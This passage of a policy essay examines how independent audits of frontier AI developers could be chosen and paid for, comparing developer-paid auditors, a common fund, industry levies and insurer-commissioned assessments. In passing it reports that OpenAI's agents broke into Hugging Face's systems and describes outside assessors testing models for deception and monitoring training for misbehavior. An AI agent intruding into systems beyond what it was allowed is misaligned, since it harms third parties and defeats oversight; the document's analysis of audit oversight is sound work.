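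The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses. Democrats will then control the House and the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). A bill in the new Congress is therefore more likely to resemble Trahan's version than July's.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

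Developers have begun to arrange outside evaluations themselves. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before findings are published.

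On November 16, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo and three other assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

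OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says neither Transluce nor its staff will take money for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing, devices and office space. So Transluce's other funders are, in effect, paying its staff to check OpenAI's work.

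Goodfire is closer to an ordinary contractor, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz also relays a report on his blog that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If OpenAI had bought it, the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests would have disqualified Goodfire as OpenAI's yearly auditor. A failed offer probably would not, although it might affect how the two companies treat each other.

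Publication terms have improved. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing, and even the contract terms were confidential. Apollo may now publicly describe the conditions of its work. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

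Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find evidence of it in the logs, Apollo may report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

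Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it has agreed to work on at least one of these. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version, so it will learn of any serious problem Transluce finds in an internal model, even though the public will not.

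Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over access. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and the employees they may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

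Refusing a fee doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Transluce takes no money under its agreement with OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves its staff, decides on its requests for more access and can decide whether to invite it back, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could take the developer's money and still have a legal right to the access it reasonably needed, which would put it in a stronger position than Transluce for some investigations.

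### Repeat business and the safeguards against it

The main objection to letting developers choose and pay their auditors is that auditors want repeat business, so they have a reason to overlook a serious failing. Researchers have measured how payment affects inspectors in other industries, but even without that evidence, the incentive is clear enough that most supporters of this arrangement propose safeguards.

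Licensing works by putting all of an auditor's business at risk. Suppose an auditor has N clients, each equally profitable, and discovers a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and keeps N − 1. If it keeps quiet, it keeps all N unless the government finds out and revokes its license, which happens with probability p. On average it then keeps (1 − p)N clients. Honesty is more profitable when

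N − 1 > (1 − p)N, or p > 1/N.

To make honesty more profitable, the government must catch a dishonest auditor more than 17% of the time if the auditor has six clients, and more than half the time if it has two. An auditor with one client loses all its business whether it loses that client by being honest or loses its license, so no probability of losing the license makes honesty more profitable. Real auditors also care about their reputation and about safety, which lowers the required probability. But that probability doubles if a second client leaves because it dislikes strict auditors.

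Two provisions of the FRONTIER Act would strengthen this incentive. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which would make a lenient IVO more likely to be caught. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to carry out. With lawsuits largely barred, the risk of losing its license would have to be an IVO's main reason to be strict, whereas an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money.

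A signed opinion makes a particular person answerable. Under the bill, the lead assessor would have to certify that each report was accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to sign an opinion on whether those fixes were adequate. The summary of findings that goes to the Under Secretary would have to include that opinion, so it would be hard to hide a concern in vague language.

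Individual assessors may have personal conflicts of interest, such as hoping for a well-paid job at the company they are assessing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. Cooling-off periods usually bar people from moving between the assessor and the company for a set time.

Rotating auditors gives each one less to gain from pleasing a client. If an auditor makes $200,000 profit a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten more years, an honest report could cost it $2 million. If the contract must end next year, the most it can lose is $200,000. In the final year of a term that can't be renewed, the auditor has no future fees from that contract to lose, unless the developer can dismiss it early. American law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's financial audit to step down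 after five years, but the company can keep the same firm. European Union law generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions.

A revenue cap limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. In the European Union, an accounting firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that client's audit committee. The FRONTIER Act's sections on audits and IVOs include neither rotation nor a revenue cap, although the Under Secretary might add them for IVOs through the conflict-of-interest rules.

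Both would be difficult in such a small market. Under a strict 15% cap, an auditor that worked only for AI developers would need at least seven clients, and only six companies signed the White House Accord, so it would need other income, such as government contracts or donations. A 25% cap would require only four clients, but the market would have room for very few auditors if each needed four of the same six clients. Rotation requires a qualified replacement. OpenAI gave its four assessors four different jobs, and a team that specializes in reviewing tests for deception can't easily take over from one that monitors training runs.

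## The case for a common fund that chooses and pays the auditor

Rotation and revenue caps reduce what an auditor can gain by pleasing its client. With a common fund, a separate body chooses and pays the auditor, so the developer is no longer the client. The auditor can then report a serious failing without losing future work, as long as the developer has no influence over who gets the next job.

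A law or an agreement between developers must first specify which companies pay into the fund and on what basis, such as a percentage of revenue. An organization independent of developers and auditors collects and holds the money. It also keeps a list of qualified auditors, grouped by specialty. When an audit is due, the organization excludes any auditors with a conflict of interest, picks one of the rest by lot or by a formula, and pays a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. If the developer objects to the auditor or disputes a finding, a panel outside the fund hears the complaint. The panel needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise delay an audit for months by objecting to one auditor after another.

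Pooling the money achieves little if each developer still picks its own auditor, so an experiment in Gujarat, India, both paid pollution auditors centrally and assigned them at random.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar design, based on nine case studies of auditing in high-risk American industries. Firms would be appointed to each audit from a pool, according to their expertise, and funded by both public money and industry fees. The study compares how the nine systems divide work between public and private auditors. It doesn't measure which systems catch the most problems, so it is weak evidence that a pool would work better.

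### The plan for an AI Assessment Fund

The most specific plan for AI is Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (July 2025). They propose that the leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, which for an AI company are mostly data centers and chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would bring the contributors together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and donors could also contribute.

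The fund would select and pay the assessors. To qualify, an assessor would need a record of adversarial testing and good security of its own. Assessors could work on the same company only for a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work. Koivula and Tlaie also want penalties for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would have little power to enforce them, because a developer that disliked its assessor could stop contributing.

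Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives contributions of

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

They compare this with what large American companies typically pay for their financial audits. Capital spending has since grown quickly. In early 2026, Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. At the midpoints, 0.05% comes to $90 million for Alphabet and about $63 million for Meta. These are upper limits, because the totals include data centers for search, advertising and cloud customers, and the plan counts only spending on general-purpose AI. If half of Alphabet's spending counted, it would owe $45 million. The fund would need a rule for dividing the cost of a data center that trains models on some days and serves cloud customers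 on others, and tens of millions of dollars would depend on that rule.

Even the original rate would raise more than auditors could use at first. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid $10 million to $50 million each, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million a year. AAL-2 audits of all six would cost about $6 million, at about $1 million each, and two shared biology trials a year would add $3.8 million. If each company instead had a $5 million assessment, which is in the range for AAL-3, the total including the trials would be only about $34 million.

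The supply of auditors limits the fund more than money does. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI probably costs around $500,000 per person per year, and at that price $300 million would pay for 600 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. A fund of that size would mostly bid up their wages unless it also trained new auditors. A levy of about 0.006% of spending would raise $34 million from six companies that each spent $100 billion.

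This supports Brundage and colleagues' remark that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. They list industry levies and regulator-run pools among the alternatives to having the audited company pay, along with payment by insurers or business customers. But they endorse none of these alternatives, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

### What to charge for

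New York has already passed a compulsory levy on AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of administering the law.

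The levy pays for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It doesn't pay for auditors. The Act's rules on transparency and incident reporting don't require developers to hire any either, though large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that developers will pay "pro rata assessments". The Act's clause on these assessments doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's share, so equal shares and shares in proportion to revenue both seem possible.

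The choice of base can change a company's bill enormously. Suppose a fund needs $10 million from two developers:

- Developer A has revenue of $45 billion and capital spending of $99 billion. It used 6 × 10²⁷ operations to train its models, and auditors need 12,000 hours to review them.
- Developer B has revenue of $5 billion and capital spending of $1 billion, because it rents its computing. It used 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and its records are so poor that auditors need 18,000 hours.

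| Charging base | A pays | B pays | How a developer could lower its bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per company | $5 million | $5 million | Stay just below the size at which the fee applies |
| Revenue | $9 million | $1 million | Sell AI in a bundle and attribute most of the price to the other products |
| Training compute | $6 million | $4 million | Train a smaller model and let it use more computing to answer each question |
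| Capital spending | $9.9 million | $0.1 million | Rent data centers instead of building them |
| Hours of review | $4 million | $6 million | Keep better records, or give auditors less to examine |

Capital spending looks like the worst of these bases, at least as companies usually report it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they could pay far less into the fund than Google for training a similar model. Koivula and Tlaie chose capital spending so that the fund would grow with AI development. Counting rental payments too would keep that link without favoring companies that rent.

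Training compute tracks what a model can do more closely, but the relationship is weakening. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the compute used in the first stage of training, because later reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses to produce answers now matter more. New York's definition of a frontier model counts reinforcement learning and other later training, but not the compute a model uses after release.

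A charge based on revenue is the easiest to check, because large companies already have audited accounts and the frontier-model laws already use revenue thresholds. But a developer funded by investors rather than sales could train a dangerous model and owe almost nothing, so the charge needs a minimum payment.

Charging by the hour comes closest to the polluter-pays principle, since a developer whose model is harder to check pays more. It also rewards good record-keeping. But it gives the developer a reason to discourage questions, since every extra interview adds to the bill. The fund could reduce this problem by covering only part of the cost with hourly charges and the rest with a percentage of developers' revenue.

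### Drug fees

Congress introduced user fees for prescription drugs in 1992, under which a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review its application. The fee for fiscal year 2027 is $4,600,753 for an application that requires clinical data and half that for one that doesn't, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each product in the program. Different strengths of a drug can count as separate products, but Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) reports a limit of five per application.

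These fees go toward reviewing evidence. The company still has to pay for the clinical trials that produce the evidence, which usually cost far more. An AI fund would cover more work if it paid auditors to run their own capability evaluations as well as review the developer's.

The FDA calculates how much revenue it needs, then divides the cost among the companies it expects to pay. The application fee depends on the average number of paid applications over the past ten years. As a result, the fee fell by 1.7% for 2027 even though the program's base revenue rose by almost 6%, to $1.515 billion. The ten-year average also prevents a single year with few applications from sharply raising the fee.

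A drug company can't choose its reviewer or take its application to a rival agency, and it doesn't get a discount for a favorable decision. One full application fee is only 0.3% of the program's base revenue, so the FDA can displease any single applicant with little risk to its budget. The drug industry as a whole has more influence, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates with the industry before each renewal over matters such as target review times. The current term ends in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Researchers disagree about how the program has affected speed and safety.

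Small companies pay less under some of the FDA's other programs. The FDA charges $636,732 for a full medical device application, but $159,183 if the applicant is a small business. Generic drug makers pay an annual fee based on their size, and small firms pay a tenth of what large firms pay. An AI fund could use similar tiers to avoid a flat fee that is trivial for Google but a severe burden for a new developer.

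### Nuclear fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, charges by the hour for work that benefits a particular company, such as reviewing its license application. It divides most of its remaining costs among license holders as annual fees. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the total to be recovered at $818.8 million, with $188.2 million from service fees and $630.6 million from annual fees. Each operating power reactor owed an annual fee of $5.554 million, plus a smaller charge for spent fuel.

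The standard hourly rate is $337. To calculate it, the NRC takes its budget for salaries, support and overhead, and divides by the hours its staff spend directly on regulatory work:

$788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours ≈ $337 per hour.

The calculation assumes 1,481 such hours a year per employee. Two years of one person's work, the size of Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, would therefore cost almost exactly $1 million at the NRC's rate. A government reviewer isn't necessarily cheaper than a private auditor once the price includes overhead.

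Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour, because Congress excluded overhead from their rate. This keeps the fee from discouraging new designs, and fees no longer cover that overhead. An AI fund could offer new developers a similar discount, but someone else would have to pay the difference.

A reactor owner has little control over the NRC's income or staff. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the law requires the agency to recover about 100% of it through fees, apart from certain excluded activities. If an inspector finds a fault, the owner can't refuse to pay those fees or hire a different inspector. Owners do have an interest in a smaller agency, since they pay for most of it, and they can lobby Congress for one.

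### The levy behind American audit inspections

American listed companies pay a levy that funds inspections of the financial auditors they hire. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, carries out the inspections and can punish audit firms for poor work. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* puts the 2026 levy at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and securities brokers and dealers pay the rest.

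The audit firms that the board inspects are therefore not the levy's main payers, so they can't threaten to withhold its income. Nor can a listed company reduce its share of the levy by choosing a lenient auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the board, must approve both its budget and the levy. According to an SEC order on the 2026 budget, the levy may not exceed the expenses that the law allows the board to recover.

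Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would cost less than a fund that paid for every audit, and it could work alongside a system in which developers pay their auditors. But the developer would still choose its auditor, so the inspectors would have to catch leniency after it had happened.

### The board that would have assigned credit raters

In 2010, Congress came close to ending a form of auditee-pays in finance. Banks that combined mortgages and other loans into bonds chose and paid the credit rating agency that assessed the bonds' risk. Critics blamed this arrangement for the high ratings of many risky bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

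Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to create a board that would choose which agency gave each new bond of this kind its first rating. MinnPost (2010) reported that the board could assign agencies at random or use a partly random formula that favored those with better records. The Senate approved the amendment 64 to 35.

Standard & Poor's, one of the largest agencies, argued that assignment would weaken competition and make ratings more alike. It also feared that investors would see an assigned rating as a government endorsement and rely on it too heavily. Senator Christopher Dodd, the wider financial reform bill's main author, saw merit in the idea but wanted more study of its possible side effects, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*.

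The study replaced the board when the House and Senate combined their bills that June. Fox News' *Lawmakers put off overhaul of risk rating agencies for Wall Street firms* reported that House Democrats proposed the change, and that Franken accepted it as a compromise that would still lead to "definite action". Shares in Moody's and in the owner of Standard & Poor's rose 5% on the news, according to Fortune's *Moody's, S&P get a study break* (2010). Investors evidently expected the board to cost the agencies money, though the rise doesn't show whether they feared more honest ratings or a badly run board.

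Franken had some reason for optimism. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study unless it found that an alternative would serve the public better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. SEC staff delivered the study in December 2012, more than two years after the vote. The Commission "expressed no view" on the findings, according to the title page of the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). The SEC held a public roundtable in May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system. By then the crisis had eased, and the law had no fallback if the SEC did nothing.

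The progressive American think tank CEPR (2015) wrote that the main substantive argument against Franken's plan was that it might assign a bond to an agency that wasn't qualified to rate it. CEPR replied that a bank shouldn't be selling a bond too complicated for a major rating agency to understand. That reply works less well for AI, because a frontier model may be difficult to assess even when its developer has done nothing wrong, and an expert in deception tests may know little about biological weapons. An AI fund would have to assign auditors within specialties, some of which might have only two or three qualified candidates.

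Franken's formula would also be harder to use for AI. Over time, investors can compare a rating agency's predictions with the number of bonds that default. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar record. The fund could instead pay a second auditor to repeat a sample of the work, then give fewer jobs to auditors who missed problems that the second one found.

### Objections to a common fund

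Competition law is one obstacle to a voluntary fund. Developers are rivals, and an agreement between them about which tests to buy could be used to delay a competitor's release or keep safety spending low. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit administrator would help. It would help most if developers had no vote on individual audit assignments and saw no confidential information about each other's models. A compulsory levy would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

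A common fund also lets whoever controls its budget weaken every audit at once. Under auditee-pays, a developer that wanted weaker audits could influence only its own auditor. The PCAOB recently faced this kind of pressure. In January 2026, the SEC approved a 9.4% cut to the board's budget and an 18.4% cut to the levy. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%.

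SEC Chair Paul Atkins defended budget control as a check on a powerful board. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, he said the levy "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it. That is a fair argument for outside control, since a body that can charge companies whatever it likes has little reason to be careful with their money. The cuts show how quickly a supervisor can reduce a fund's resources, even when the law guarantees the levy, though they don't prove that inspections will get worse. Setting an AI fund's budget for several years at a time, or letting it keep a reserve, would slow such cuts.

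A common fund also makes costs harder to control. A developer that buys its own audit can compare prices, whereas a fund passes its costs on to companies that can't leave. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the budget behind the standard hourly rate fell by 3.3% in 2026, but the hours of direct regulatory work fell by almost 9%, so the rate rose from $318 to $337. Reactor owners' annual fees also rose by 4.4%, partly because of construction costs for an office relocation. The NRC is now introducing fixed caps on its service fees to encourage efficiency. Caps protect applicants from unlimited bills, but an auditor that reaches a cap has to finish the audit at its own expense or end it early.

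Splitting costs equally also weakens the polluter-pays incentive. If six developers split all costs equally and one of them builds a model that needs an extra $1 million of testing, that developer pays only about $167,000 of it and its rivals pay the rest. Charging part of the bill by the hour would restore much of the incentive.

Finally, a regulator funded by fees may hesitate to put a payer out of business. The risk is greater in AI than in medicine because there are so few large developers. With six equal contributors, each would provide 17% of the fund's income, compared with the 0.3% that one application fee provides at the FDA. If the fund had to recover a fixed budget of $60 million and one developer closed, the other five would each pay $12 million instead of $10 million. The fund's income would not fall, but the remaining developers would have a new reason to complain about its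 budget. Some public money would reduce the dependence on fees. Even at the NRC, which recovers most of its costs from fees, $152.6 million of the $971.5 million budget for 2026 was exempt from fee recovery.

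## The case for making insurers pay for the assessment

A common fund can stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor, but the auditor still loses little if it clears a dangerous model. An insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay for the damage. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that frontier developers carry liability insurance, which compensates people the developer harms, and that the insurer commission the assessment.

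### From premium to claim

Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. A developer would ask insurers for quotes, and each insurer would examine the developer's models and safeguards before setting a premium, the yearly price of the cover. The insurer could use its own specialists or hire an evaluation firm. The developer would still fund the work through its premium, but the evaluators would work for the insurer.

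Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. After a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, the insurer would reassess the developer and could raise the premium. It could also refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem. If a model harmed someone and a court held the developer liable, the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit.

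Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 6% a year. Expected claims are then $18 million a year (6% of $300 million). The insurer also spends $1 million on the assessment and needs $5 million for overheads and a return on its capital. A careful insurer charges $24 million, while a lenient one puts the chance of a claim at 2% and charges $12 million.

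| | Careful assessment | Lenient assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly chance of a claim | 6% | 2% |
| Premium | $24 million | $12 million |
| Expected claims at the true 6% | $18 million | $18 million |
| Assessment, overheads and return on capital | $6 million | $6 million |
| Insurer's average yearly result | Breaks even | Loses $12 million |
| What a hired auditor would earn for the same assessment | $1 million | $1 million |

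A lenient insurer wins the business with a cheaper quote but ends up worse off, while the auditor earns its $1 million either way. An insurer that overestimated the chance, putting it at 10%, would have to quote $36 million and would probably lose the client to a rival.

The $24 million premium is 8% of the limit. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) expects them to charge about 6% to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

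An insurer's mistake can take years to show. If the chance of a claim is 6% a year, ten years will pass without one 54% of the time, and the lenient insurer would look profitable throughout. The employee who set the price may have left by the time a claim arrives.

Insurance also makes the developer less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. For this reason, Weil wants developers to pay a share of each loss themselves. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks and conditions prevent more damage than the developer's reduced care causes.

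The case for making insurers pay depends on courts holding developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless liability law does. If nobody can trace a harm to a model, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to price that risk. Contracts can also weaken the insurer's incentive by limiting what a developer owes. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at what that customer paid in the last 12 months, though the cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report that Fathom funded.

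### Fires, boilers, cars and reactors

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when electric wiring, then new, burned buildings down. The laboratory tested electrical equipment, and its mark became an informal test of whether something was insurable.

Insurers no longer fund UL. Manufacturers now pay it to test their own products, and people still trust its mark despite this auditee-pays arrangement. Weil argues that this is because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so manufacturers need tests that buyers believe. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

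UL also worked on a technology that changed more slowly than AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1995 UL investigated a device that detects dangerous sparking in wiring, and issued a standard for it in late 1996. The American electrical code required the device in 1999. An AI standard that took four years would arrive several generations of models too late.

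Boiler insurance is closer to Weil's proposal, because the insurer inspected the equipment it covered. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together, so an inspector who missed a cracked plate could cost the company money. One explosion rarely damaged another customer's boiler, so the insurer could spread its risk over many boilers. But a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

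American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which publishes crash-test ratings. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so safer cars save insurers money. Joint funding also solves a problem Trout identifies, which is that an insurer that funds safety work alone helps rivals, who can then offer its customers a lower price. However, these insurers cover drivers, while Weil's would cover the developer, the equivalent of the carmaker. A closer AI equivalent would be a laboratory funded by the insurers of businesses that use AI. Trout and colleagues recommend an industry research body of this kind. At first, it would have far less data than car insurers, who can compare crash ratings with a huge number of real accidents.

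Nuclear insurers had little accident history when they started. Private companies wouldn't cover commercial reactors at a price utilities could pay until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Private insurers now cover about the first $500 million of damage, reactor operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Operators pay their share only after an accident, including one at another operator's plant.

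American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adjusts each premium according to what the inspectors find. This is good evidence that insurers can do detailed technical assessments for a few large customers. But CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one federal regulator. Businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, so it could be hard even to tell which losses came from the same failure. Nuclear insurers also work alongside government inspectors, so their record doesn't support Weil's hope that the government could oversee the system without its own AI expertise.

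Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements remained shallow. The insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have financed more attacks. They had money at stake, but an insurer can also protect itself with low coverage limits and exclusions, which don't make the customer safer.

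CSIS answers that cyber insurers had no good way to inspect their customers' systems, and that licensed IVOs could provide one for AI. An insurer that relied on an IVO's report would still lose money if the report was wrong. Connecticut may test this combination of insurers and IVOs. House Bill 5222, which its governor signed on June 2, lets the state license up to five IVOs in a pilot that starts in July 2027.

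### What insurers cover in 2026

Many ordinary business policies cover harm from AI without mentioning it. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI doesn't charge for the risk or pay anyone to assess it.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers, and its optional AI exclusions became available in January 2026. One of these, *Exclusion* (2025), withdraws cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when it arises from generative AI. The law firm Fenwick describes a broader exclusion that also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Verisk wrote the exclusions after insurers asked for help with the new risk, according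 to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. A lawyer quoted in Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers will apply the exclusions.

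Specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, with limits of up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. AIUC requires its customers to meet a safety standard that includes quarterly outside tests, so it already runs a small version of Weil's model for companies that build or use AI agents. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

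Frontier developers need much larger policies. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds.

A legal mandate would create demand for cover, but Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million per developer. Trout would still require about $2 billion or more of cover, for specified catastrophes only. Trout would also press the leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool. At an annual premium of 8% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $160 million a year, 32 times the price of a $5 million assessment.

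Trout would also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A developer insured this way would again choose its own assessor. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives.

A mutual would probably be the only insurer in its market, so it wouldn't face the competition that Weil relies on to keep premiums accurate. But it might do more to prevent accidents. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The homeowner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighborhood gains from it. A mutual that covered every frontier developer would have a similar reason to pay for safety research. The drawback is that developers would own the body that assessed them.

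### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy covers at most $300 million expects to pay only $300,000. A precaution that halved the risk would save the public $50 million a year and the insurer $150,000. If the precaution cost $1 million, the insurer couldn't sensibly offer a premium discount large enough to persuade the developer to take it.

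A higher limit helps only until the insurer runs out of capital. If $10 billion of claims would bankrupt an insurer, it loses no more when the damage reaches $10 trillion. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, but not a 1-in-1,000-year loss, which has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in catastrophes like these than a paid auditor does.

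One remedy is to require all frontier developers, like nuclear reactor operators, to share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. Split among six developers, $100 billion in damages would be about $17 billion each. Alphabet and Meta, which each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending this year, could probably pay that, but a smaller developer might not be able to. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If an AI catastrophe cost that much, each developer would owe about $2.7 trillion, far more than any of them could pay. Sharing the cost would also give developers a reason to monitor their rivals, though they could do little without access to each other's unreleased models.

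Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors in advance. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, a separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral, and the developer pays them a regular return for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happens, the collateral goes toward claims, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But tying up the full sum is expensive, and Trout and colleagues report that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also need somebody to assess the developer before they could price the bond.

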